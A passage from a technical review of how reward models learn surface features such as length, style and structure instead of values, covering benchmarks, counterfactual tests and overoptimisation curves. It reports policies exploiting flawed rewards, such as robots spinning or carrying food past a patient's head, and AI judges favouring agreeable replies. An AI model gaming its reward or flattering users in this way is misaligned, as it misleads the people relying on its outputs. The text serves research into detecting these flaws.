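Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme form, in which a network learns only the simplest features that solve the task, even when more complex ones would be more robust. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a network trained on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. Each half predicted the label perfectly in training. On test images where the halves disagreed and the bottom half gave the correct label, the network followed the digit every time and scored 0%. But it had formed a usable internal representation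 of the bottom half, so a network can detect a feature without using it in its answers.

Part of the explanation is the order in which a network learns features. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that a two-layer network's output early in training depends almost entirely on the surface feature if that feature is much less noisy than the intended one, even when the intended feature predicts the label better.

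Reward models for text go through a similar phase. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Very early in training, a model agreed with the voters on 82% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. For the rest of training, it kept its accuracy on the first group and, for most of that time, slowly improved on the second.

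### High accuracy and the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest early demonstration that preference learning can go wrong in this way even with clean labels. The team trained small reward models on 52,326 pairs of simulated robot movements. A known true reward generated the labels, and the models could observe everything that reward depended on. The team then trained one robot with the learned reward and another with the true one.

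| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon closer to the mouth and moving it further back were almost indistinguishable in the training data. The reward model learned to reward moving it back, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

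Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that a model relies on something that accompanies the cause of a label instead of on the cause itself. In the robot examples, the reward models were 93% to 98% accurate on new pairs, which gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Several of their variations match the linear example. In a separate feeding experiment, the reward model couldn't observe the food, which is like having a very noisy reading. It put more weight on how close the spoon was to the mouth and on irrelevant joint movements. Success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot spilled the food on the way. In the itching task, neither more pairs nor a larger reward model solved the problem, but performance improved greatly when the team gave the model a clearer reading of the value by adding an input that directly showed whether the robot had scratched.

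In the linear example, random label noise shrinks both weights equally and does not harm the ranking. In the robot experiments, it left test accuracy high but made the resulting behaviour much worse, so networks must be vulnerable to label noise in some way that the example leaves out.

### Exceptions learned by heart

A two-weight model has to accept its errors on pairs where the value and the surface feature conflict. A network with a billion parameters can remember those pairs one by one and leave its general rule as it was. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this in PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets from the previous section. They trained the same reward model, built on a version of Llama with a billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five, which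 allowed them to calculate

memorisation = accuracy on the pair when it was in the training data − accuracy when it was not

They then had other models annotate every response for 84 features, added the datasets' metadata on users and responses, and examined which of these predicted memorisation.

The reward models favoured longer, more complex responses in pairs they hadn't seen. When annotators had preferred the shorter response, the models tended to get the pair right only if it had been in the training data. In PRISM, the most strongly memorised group contained very brief winning responses, some of them a single word. The models also tended to score compliant responses above refusals, and had to memorise the pairs where the refusal won. A developer who adds a few exceptions to a dataset may therefore see the training loss fall without any change in how the model scores new responses.

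The reward models also learned patterns that came from how researchers had assembled the data. The strongest predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models weren't given this information, but they could infer it from the text, and they did badly on new pairs in which people had rejected the response from a usually popular model. Pukdee and colleagues' analysis allows for a reward model learning to tell writers apart, and this seems to happen in practice.

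In Community Alignment, where all responses came from one model, the user mattered more. Accuracy on new pairs was much lower for people with at most a secondary education. They didn't differ from other users in their command of English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised something specific to this group through its prompts and choices, but can't say what.

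They also found that the models memorised easy pairs (those where one response was far better) more than difficult ones, which they regard as wasted capacity. The training objective for PRISM required larger score differences on easy pairs, which may explain part of the effect, but the same pattern appeared with Community Alignment.

The experiment probably overstates how much a production reward model memorises, because the team trained for three passes through the data. One pass is the standard precaution, and it also gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. The estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs, and the results are associations, so they don't prove that a particular feature caused the memorisation. A smaller check on PRISM with a model three times as large gave the same ranking of features and slightly more memorisation.

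### Values that were there before training

A reward model starts out as a language model already trained on a large part of the internet, and some of its judgements come from that training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their top scores to different words: "Love" for the model built on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Llama.

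Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as success and ability, higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about communion, such as family and friendship, lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency, while those for Llama-based models included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

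Since reward models found online differ in many ways, the team also trained their own from both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then remained. The team also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and the Llama and Gemma versions needed roughly 100,000 pairs to become similar. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that group's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's behaviour.

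Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assign to these words before any preference training. The difference probably survives that training because few preference pairs set independence against relationships, so it hardly affects the loss and training does little to change it.

This matters for the woman considering chemotherapy because Response A stresses that the decision is hers, while Response B stresses how much her family wants her around. Llama-based reward models might favor A and Gemma-based ones B, and any such preference would not have come from her or the annotators. Scores for single words are only weak evidence that these preferences exist, though earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

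### Where scale has helped

If the linear example is a good guide, a reward model that measures the value more accurately should rely less on surface features. A larger or better base model should therefore help, and if it never did, that would be evidence against this explanation. It would be stronger evidence against it if a model improved just from more data of the same kind, since the example implies that such data wouldn't help.

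Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. As data and model size grew, the models' choices tended to correlate less with the length or formatting of the answers, though still more than the voters' choices did. The models also got steadily better at rejecting well-written answers that contained errors or missed the question. When the team used them to pick the best of 256 responses, models with more training picked shorter ones.

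More data of the same kind can therefore help a large network. The network can use the pairs in which the shorter answer won to learn to read the content better, which makes s² smaller in the example. The claim that more data can't help is true only while the network's reading of the value stays fixed. But Wang and colleagues had up to 15 million pairs for this, whereas Verhoeven and colleagues used fewer than 200,000 from two datasets combined.

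The improvement also didn't extend to tests of subjective preference, such as votes from Chatbot Arena, where more training data brought no gain. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because the judges in these tests reward style themselves. When they adjusted for style, the largest model did better than a smaller one on most of these tests, but more data still made no difference, and they leave the reason open. A question about whether to stop chemotherapy is more like these tests than like a programming question on StackExchange. The Deep Value Benchmark, one of the tests in the next section, checks more directly whether a model has learned a value or the surface features that accompany it.

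Other evidence on scale is mixed. *Think Twice* (2023) found that language models with more parameters and more pretraining generally relied less on shortcuts when answering questions about a text. But in Christian and colleagues' comparisons of base models, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size. Larger models may identify a value more accurately, but their initial values may also be harder to change.

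Small reward models can improve too if their developers target a known bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined several models trained not to favour longer responses, including one with 0.6 billion parameters. Removing the remaining influence of length changed their scores by less than 10% for shorter responses, and by up to 20% for long responses in one model.

Length is the surface feature people usually know to check, but a reward model can also respond to claims about a reply's quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that correctly ranked August 2, 1776 above July 4 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The ranking reversed when the researchers added a sentence to the wrong answer saying that it was helpful and safe, and a warning to the right one that it might be misleading. They were searching for such reversals, so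 the example doesn't show how common they are. But a reply that tells the woman not to give up could also include a claim that it is safe and helpful, and a reward model with no length bias might still score it higher for that.

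## Tests that separate a learned value from its surface

A test can reveal a shortcut only if it includes pairs that the shortcut and the value would rank differently. Few of the pairs held back from the training data are of this kind, which is why Tien and colleagues' reward models could do well on them and still lead the robots to the wrong behavior.

Public benchmarks can have the same weakness. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches datasets for surface features that predict the labels, and applies it to RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Apologetic refusals perfectly predicted the preferred response in the safety questions, and Markdown headers predicted the label in the questions about factual accuracy. A reward model could do well on both sets of questions without assessing safety or accuracy.

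Developers can check a test set by measuring how well style alone predicts its labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained one classifier on the frequencies of common function words and another on measures such as length and punctuation. Neither classified more than 65% of the benchmark's responses correctly, so a reward model that does much better must be using something other than these features.

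A more direct test uses pairs where the surface feature no longer accompanies the value. In the simulated robot tasks of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), accuracy on unfamiliar pairs correlated at 0.92 with the robots' success. Robot tasks are much simpler than conversations, but the result suggests that accuracy on such pairs predicts behaviour better than the usual accuracy measure does.

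### Tying a value to a style, then swapping them

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) first pairs a value with a style so that either could explain a user's choices, and then separates them. A language model reads a list of choices that an imaginary user has made between AI assistants. In one example, the user always picks a legal assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends updates only when necessary. The model then has to predict the user's choice between an assistant that avoids harm but sends few updates and one that corrects errors and sends many. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so a model that always follows the style scores 0.

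The benchmark uses eleven values. Six come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties: beneficence, fidelity, justice, non-maleficence, reparation and self-improvement. The other five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values: security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. GPT-4o proposed the styles as pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. Crowdworkers rated how shallow each pair was, how evenly people would divide over it and how widely it applied, and the team kept 20 pairs.

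Crowdworkers also checked the descriptions of the assistants. When they knew which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. When they knew which value and style each description should express, they matched them correctly in 98% of 210 trials. But nobody took the swapped test itself, so there is no human score for comparison. In the legal example, the difference in values is subtle, since one assistant tries to prevent problems and the other finds and fixes errors. The difference in how often they give updates is obvious, so many people might also have chosen based on the updates.

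The team gave 12,000 questions to each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and got 104,725 usable answers. On average, the models followed the value 30% of the time.

| Condition | Share of predictions that follow the value |
|---|---|
| All models | 0.30 |
| Lowest model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.23 |
| Highest model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.40 |
| Shortest list of examples | 0.31 |
| 20 examples | 0.30 |
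| 40 examples | 0.30 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.25 |
| Explicit instruction to follow the user's values | 0.33 |
| Preferred value is universalism | 0.42 |
| Preferred value is tradition | 0.51 |

The reasoning and instruction results come from a smaller set of 1,302 questions per model, on which the ordinary prompt also scored 0.30. Reasoning probably hurt because the models' explanations often mentioned the styles. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and in three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller version followed the value more often.

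The models did better with values they rated as distinctive and worse with values they rated as widely held. This analysis was exploratory, but the result would fit the explanation in the previous section if distinctive values are easier to recognise. For example, a description of an assistant that respects traditional culture and religion is hard to confuse with a description of any other value.

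The models could usually recognise a value once someone had named it. They scored 95% on a task where crowdworkers scored 91%. Their difficulty was working out from the examples that the user's choices were about the value.

### What a score of 0.30 measures

The examples can't show that the choices were about the value, because a user who cares only about updates would have made the same ones. For a careful reasoner,

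odds after the examples = odds before × P(choices if value) / P(choices if style)

where the odds compare the value explanation with the style explanation. Both explanations predict every choice equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the examples change nothing. A model that starts out 30% confident in the value will still be 30% confident after 40 examples. This matches the nearly identical scores for short and long lists. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model is inclined to assume, and a low score doesn't show that it failed to learn something the examples taught.

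Ashkinaze and colleagues accept much of this. They call the perfect link between value and style a worst case and consider differences between models more informative than the raw score.

Suppose the list included one exception, a choice where the user gave up frequent updates to avoid harm, and that users of either kind depart from their own rule 5% of the time. That choice is 19 times as likely from a user who cares about the value as from the other kind of user (0.95 / 0.05), and should raise a reasoner's confidence in the value from 30% to 89%. Real preference data usually contain some exceptions, but the benchmark doesn't test whether models would use them.

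A model's inclination towards one feature also depends on which features compete. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 examples that two features explained equally well, and found that the model strongly favoured sentiment over punctuation. Language models therefore don't always choose the shallower feature. The study also found that a strong initial bias was difficult to overcome with instructions, as the small rise from 0.30 to 0.33 suggests.

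These inclinations still matter on subjects such as stopping treatment, where a dataset may contain too few examples of warmth without respect for the patient's decision, or the reverse, to distinguish the two.

Another objection is that the nine models only read the examples, whereas preference training changes a model's parameters. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 49 values, they trained the models on 4,000 pairs from public datasets, selecting pairs where one response clearly fitted the value better. They tested each model in new scenarios where the value conflicted with another. Training consistently moved the models towards the chosen value.

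This is some evidence that preference pairs can teach more than style, because a model that had only learned to write warmly would be unlikely to act differently in a new conflict. But the team did not balance the pairs for style, and another language model judged the results. Training on one value also changed how the models treated other values. These side effects barely correlated with how similar the values' written descriptions were (0.05), but the best measures based on the models' internal activity predicted them better (0.45).

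The nine models are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a replication on newer ones. GPT-5.4's success with the life stories suggests that recent models know a good deal about what people value, but it doesn't show which explanation they would assume if a user's choices fitted both a value and a style.

### When the model knows what the user wants

The closest independent check is *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a written profile of a user's values and preferred style, so they did not have to infer either. The values came from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and the styles covered length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Each model then chose between two replies for that user. The team tested four language models as judges and two trained reward models.

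All six models favoured style when one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. On average, they chose the style match 33 percentage points more often, so they followed the value about a third of the time. A trained reward model had the largest gap, at 47 points. The models still favoured style when the team cut the value statements in the profiles from about 200 to four, the same number as for style, and made sure that at least one was relevant. The difficulty of finding the relevant value among so many statements therefore probably doesn't fully explain the result.

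The models weren't necessarily wrong. These users had asked for both things, and the prompt in this test didn't specify which mattered more. Someone who has asked for short answers may reasonably be annoyed by a long one that reflects their outlook. Most of the models also showed style preferences when they had no profile to follow, usually for longer and harder text.

The best model chose correctly in at most 75% of comparisons when given a full profile. Accuracy exceeded 99% with only the relevant statements, but the team had selected conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. A model can therefore understand each preference separately and still prioritize the wrong one or miss the relevant one among many others.

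### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual pairs test whether a reward model reacts to a surface feature as people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who collected the human judgements of such pairs described earlier, also gave the pairs to reward models. To make each pair, a language model rewrote a response to add more of a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original, so that both texts would contain any traces of rewriting.

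They calculated two measures:

skew = share of pairs where the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs where the reward model and most people prefer different versions

Each feature had 100 pairs, with three human judgements per pair. The table shows averages over four reward models, all trained on the collection in which structured responses tended to win.

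| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly lower than people's | About 50% | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the other figures and the overall average of 39.4%.

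A high skew isn't necessarily a fault. The reward models nearly always preferred the structured version, but so did people, and the models rarely disagreed with them. The reward models also chose the more agreeable response almost as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so similar skews don't guarantee agreement. On jargon, a judge that picked the technical version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people in about 49% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with people slightly more often than that.

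Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with a reward model's choices at +0.36 on average, but correlated slightly negatively with people's choices. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they preferred the more agreeable response roughly 75% to 85% of the time. This bias matters because AI judges now supply many of the labels used to train other models.

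The reliability of the results depends on the quality of the rewrites. The paper's appendix prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing agreement. This is probably a copying error, but if the team used that instruction, the structure pairs differed in more than structure. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise in language technology.

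### Training against the feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used counterfactual pairs as a remedy. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the label the same. In these pairs, the feature therefore appeared only in rejected responses. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, mixed in some ordinary pairs for two of the features, and trained the reward models further.

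Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness (down 22.7 points) and jargon (down 17.0). Miscalibration fell by 3.4 points for length but rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for agreement. With only 100 pairs per feature, these three changes could all be chance.

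A reward model can unlearn several biases at once. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew for length from 60% to 45% and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, closer to the human figures of 34% and 21%. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, fell by only about 0.9%. This suggests that the training did little harm to general performance, but also that ordinary benchmarks can miss these biases, because the reward models now judged many counterfactual pairs differently.

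The method trains a reward model to penalize a feature, whether or not people like it. Before retraining, the reward models preferred structured responses about as often as people did, and retraining reduced that preference by 10 points. If developers applied the method to warmth, they would add warmth only to losing replies, and the reward model would learn to penalize kindness to a woman with cancer. The method is safest for features that people rarely want, such as vagueness.

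### Benchmarks that control for style

RM-Bench applies the same idea to correctness. Each of its roughly 1,330 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response in each of three styles, which *AdaJudge* (2026) lists as concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes as a grid with three levels of difficulty. In the easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style; in the normal ones, the styles match; and in the hard ones, the incorrect response is more elaborate.

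A reward model that looked only at style would get all the easy comparisons right, about half of the normal ones and none of the hard ones. Its average would be 50%. The average can hide a weaker form of the same bias, though:

| Hypothetical reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Content with some reliance on style | 95% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
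| Content only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last two have the same average accuracy, but only one becomes unreliable when a wrong answer looks better. *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) both report accuracy averaged over the difficulty levels. The gap between easy and hard comparisons is more informative than this average about whether a model has learned a shortcut. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses only the hard comparisons. It adds a test with seven rewritten features, including authority and sentiment, and another with 1,000 pairs from public votes in which style conflicts with the voter's choice.

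Researchers can also learn more from older benchmarks by dividing them up. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) splits RewardBench into two subsets for each surface feature, one where relying on the feature helps and one where it doesn't. Two existing corrections for length often raised accuracy on the second subset but lowered it on the first. These changes would have partly cancelled out in a single overall score.

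RM-Bench doesn't test values very directly. It has 970 prompts on mathematics or safety, 228 on code, and only 129 on ordinary chat. It can test whether a reward model prefers a correct proof to a well-formatted wrong one, because people can agree on which proof is correct. A question about declining chemotherapy has no such agreed answer, so developers have to write their own test to find out what a reward model has learned about it.

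### Four replies to one question

A small version of the test pairs each of two openings with each of two endings, giving four replies to the 79-year-old woman who is considering declining a third round of chemotherapy.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain opening | "You have had two rounds of chemotherapy. Your oncologist has now offered a third, and you may decline it." |
| Warm opening | "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Two rounds of chemotherapy is a lot, and I'm glad you asked." |
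| Ending that leaves the decision to her | "Stopping would be reasonable, and so would continuing. It depends on how you would feel during the extra months and what you want them for. The decision is yours." |
| Ending that presses her to continue | "You should have the third round. Extra months are worth having, even if you feel unwell for some of them, and your family wants you around. Don't give up." |

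Both openings have 19 words and both endings have 29, so every reply has 48. Reusing the same text also avoids unintended changes that a rewriting model might make. The reward model scores each reply, and comparing the scores shows what the model responds to. The scores below are invented, and only the differences between them matter. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict how often the plain reply that leaves the decision to her would beat the warm reply that presses her.

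| What the reward model responds to | Hers, plain | Hers, warm | Press, plain | Press, warm | Plain "hers" beats warm "press" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Tone only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Both, mainly stance | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Both, mainly tone | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 27% |
| Stance, but only in warm replies | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

All five reward models would score the warm reply that leaves the decision to her higher than the plain one that presses her. If a dataset contained only pairs like that, the five models would look equally good.

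The swapped pair separates most of them, but the last row shows why it isn't enough. A result of 50% could mean that the reward model responds to neither stance nor tone, but the four scores show that it does respond to stance when the reply is warm, and only then. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) found a similar problem when a panel of language models graded explanations of investment decisions. The panel correctly gave low grades to bad reasoning, but it also severely marked down very short explanations, whatever their substance. Length barely correlated with the grade among ordinary explanations, so a simple check for length bias would have missed this.

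Many people would consider the third row the best result, since kindness is rewarded there but doesn't outweigh the woman's right to decide. Others may want the assistant to encourage her more, or to check first whether she is depressed. Developers can use the test without settling this by asking people to compare the same four replies and checking whether the reward model's pattern matches theirs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with skew and miscalibration.

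The first ending is also closer to what the woman already wants, so the test needs a second prompt, in which she is leaning towards a third round, and an ending that presses her to stop. A reward model that favours her right to decide will still give a higher score to the ending that leaves the choice to her, but one that favours agreement may not.

One set of replies proves little, because an odd phrase can change a score. Developers would need dozens of openings and endings, and patients of different ages and prognoses. The same person or model should write all the parts. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models respond slightly to how typical a text is of a particular language model. This typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average, but 4% to 16% for some models. If one model had written the warm openings and another the plain ones, developers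 would be unable to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of authorship.

Developers can use the same four replies to test a DPO-trained policy by scoring them with its implied reward. The implied reward shows what the preference training added, whereas the policy's raw probabilities also reflect what the starting model already tended to write.

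## What optimisation does to a flawed reward

The tests in the previous section use a fixed set of replies, but during training the replies change because the policy learns to write whatever the reward model scores highest. This can make an error in the reward model very important even if it rarely matters among ordinary replies.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes a reward model give it the top score, however bad the response is. A random pair of responses contains such a response about 0.2% of the time, so the error lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A developer then uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling, drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The developer keeps a flawed response 1.6% of the time with n = 16 and 63% with n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can raise this rate further, because a policy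 that produces the phrase once can learn to put it in every response.

A reward model's accuracy still helps predict the result of optimising against it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the quality of the outcome of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results.

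### The best of sixteen replies

The flaw doesn't have to be rare or bizarre. The reward model in the linear example gives a weight of 0.26 to its noisy reading of the value and 0.59 to length, because longer responses were usually better in the training data. Suppose a policy now writes 16 replies to one prompt, and among these the longer ones are no better than the shorter ones. With the value, the noise and the length each measured in standard deviations among the candidates, a reply's score is

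score = 0.265 × (value + noise) + 0.588 × length

The three parts are independent, so the variance of the score is 0.265² + 0.265² + 0.588² = 0.486, and its standard deviation is 0.697. If everything is normally distributed, the highest of 16 scores lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. Each part rises by that amount times its correlation with the score, which is its weight divided by 0.697:

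value: 0.265 / 0.697 × 1.766 = 0.67

length: 0.588 / 0.697 × 1.766 = 1.49

The noise also rises by 0.67, so the developer tends to keep a reply whose value the reward model overestimates. If length were still correlated with value as it was in training, the same reward model would have raised the value by 1.51.

The value still rises here, but less than it could have. Selection does damage only if the surface feature becomes harmful beyond its usual range. Suppose a reply's quality is its value minus 0.2 × length², so that moderate differences in length hardly matter but extreme ones do. The table shows how the selected reply differs, on average, from one picked at random.

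| Replies drawn | Score | Length | Value | Quality, after the harm from extreme length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.87 | +0.39 | +0.31 |
| 16 | +1.77 | +1.49 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +2.12 | +0.95 | +0.17 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | +2.73 | +1.23 | −0.14 |

With 1,000 draws, the reward model reports the best result of all, and the reply is worse than a random one.

### The overoptimisation curves

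*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against them, and used the gold model to score the resulting responses. The gold model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

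The curves depend on d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how quickly the improvement is lost. Under best-of-n the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The divergence itself follows from the number of draws:

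divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The team chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

The last column of the table above has roughly the same shape. The highest of n scores grows approximately in proportion to d, so the gain in value grows with d and the harm from length grows with d². Gao and colleagues interpret β in a similar way. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to always reward length, and the policy will then write answers longer than any for which this was true. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts. The simple noise in the linear example can't produce the decline, because it only makes the gain smaller than the score suggests.

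Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. The usual penalty on divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the quality a policy reached at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the amount that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

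In this experiment, the gold model is right by definition. If it scores long answers too highly, the curves include that error. The curves therefore show what a policy loses when a reward model copies the labels imperfectly, but not the further loss when the labels themselves misrepresent what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### More data, and no reward model

The 2022 experiments found no neat rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

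√(min(log M, K))

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the rest. If quality is normally distributed, even the best of 2M responses is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 40%. A developer should let the policy move further as the data grow, but only in proportion to log M.

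The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest quality reached. For the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues say optimisation is much like picking from normally distributed candidates with noisy feedback, which gives some support to the best-of-16 calculation. But their theory is about having too little data, so it doesn't cover a preference that all the annotators share.

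DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with ones people had written. As the researchers loosened the restraint on moving away from the starting model, the win rate rose and then fell. Under a loose restraint, the models often did best after seeing a quarter of the data, then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

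Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of constraint, because a policy can satisfy the DPO loss while moving probability to responses that nobody compared. Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy on preference pairs had no discernible relationship with the win rate, so this standard measurement did not predict the decline. They also tried a length penalty, which changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

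### A correction that passed its own test

A developer who knows that a reward model gives longer replies higher scores can try to subtract the effect of length from those scores. Lamparth and colleagues audited a published correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length over all replies to all prompts, then subtracts the curve. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037.

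However, best-of-n only compares replies to the same prompt. The team drew 64 replies to each prompt and calculated the correlation within each set. Four of the five reward models are recent and among the strongest, and the fifth is older.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
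| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |
| RM-RB2 (Llama, 8B) | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |

After the correction, all four recent models favoured shorter replies on AlpacaEval, which only RM-RB2 had done before. In three of them, the scores also depended more strongly on length than before. On the maths problems, this dependence grew stronger in all four models, and they favoured longer replies.

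Differences between prompts could explain this. If requests for essays get longer replies and higher scores than requests for a single fact, length and score will be correlated even if length doesn't affect how the reward model scores two essays against each other. Subtracting the overall trend then penalises the longer essay for no reason. In maths, if harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, the same correction would favour the longer solution.

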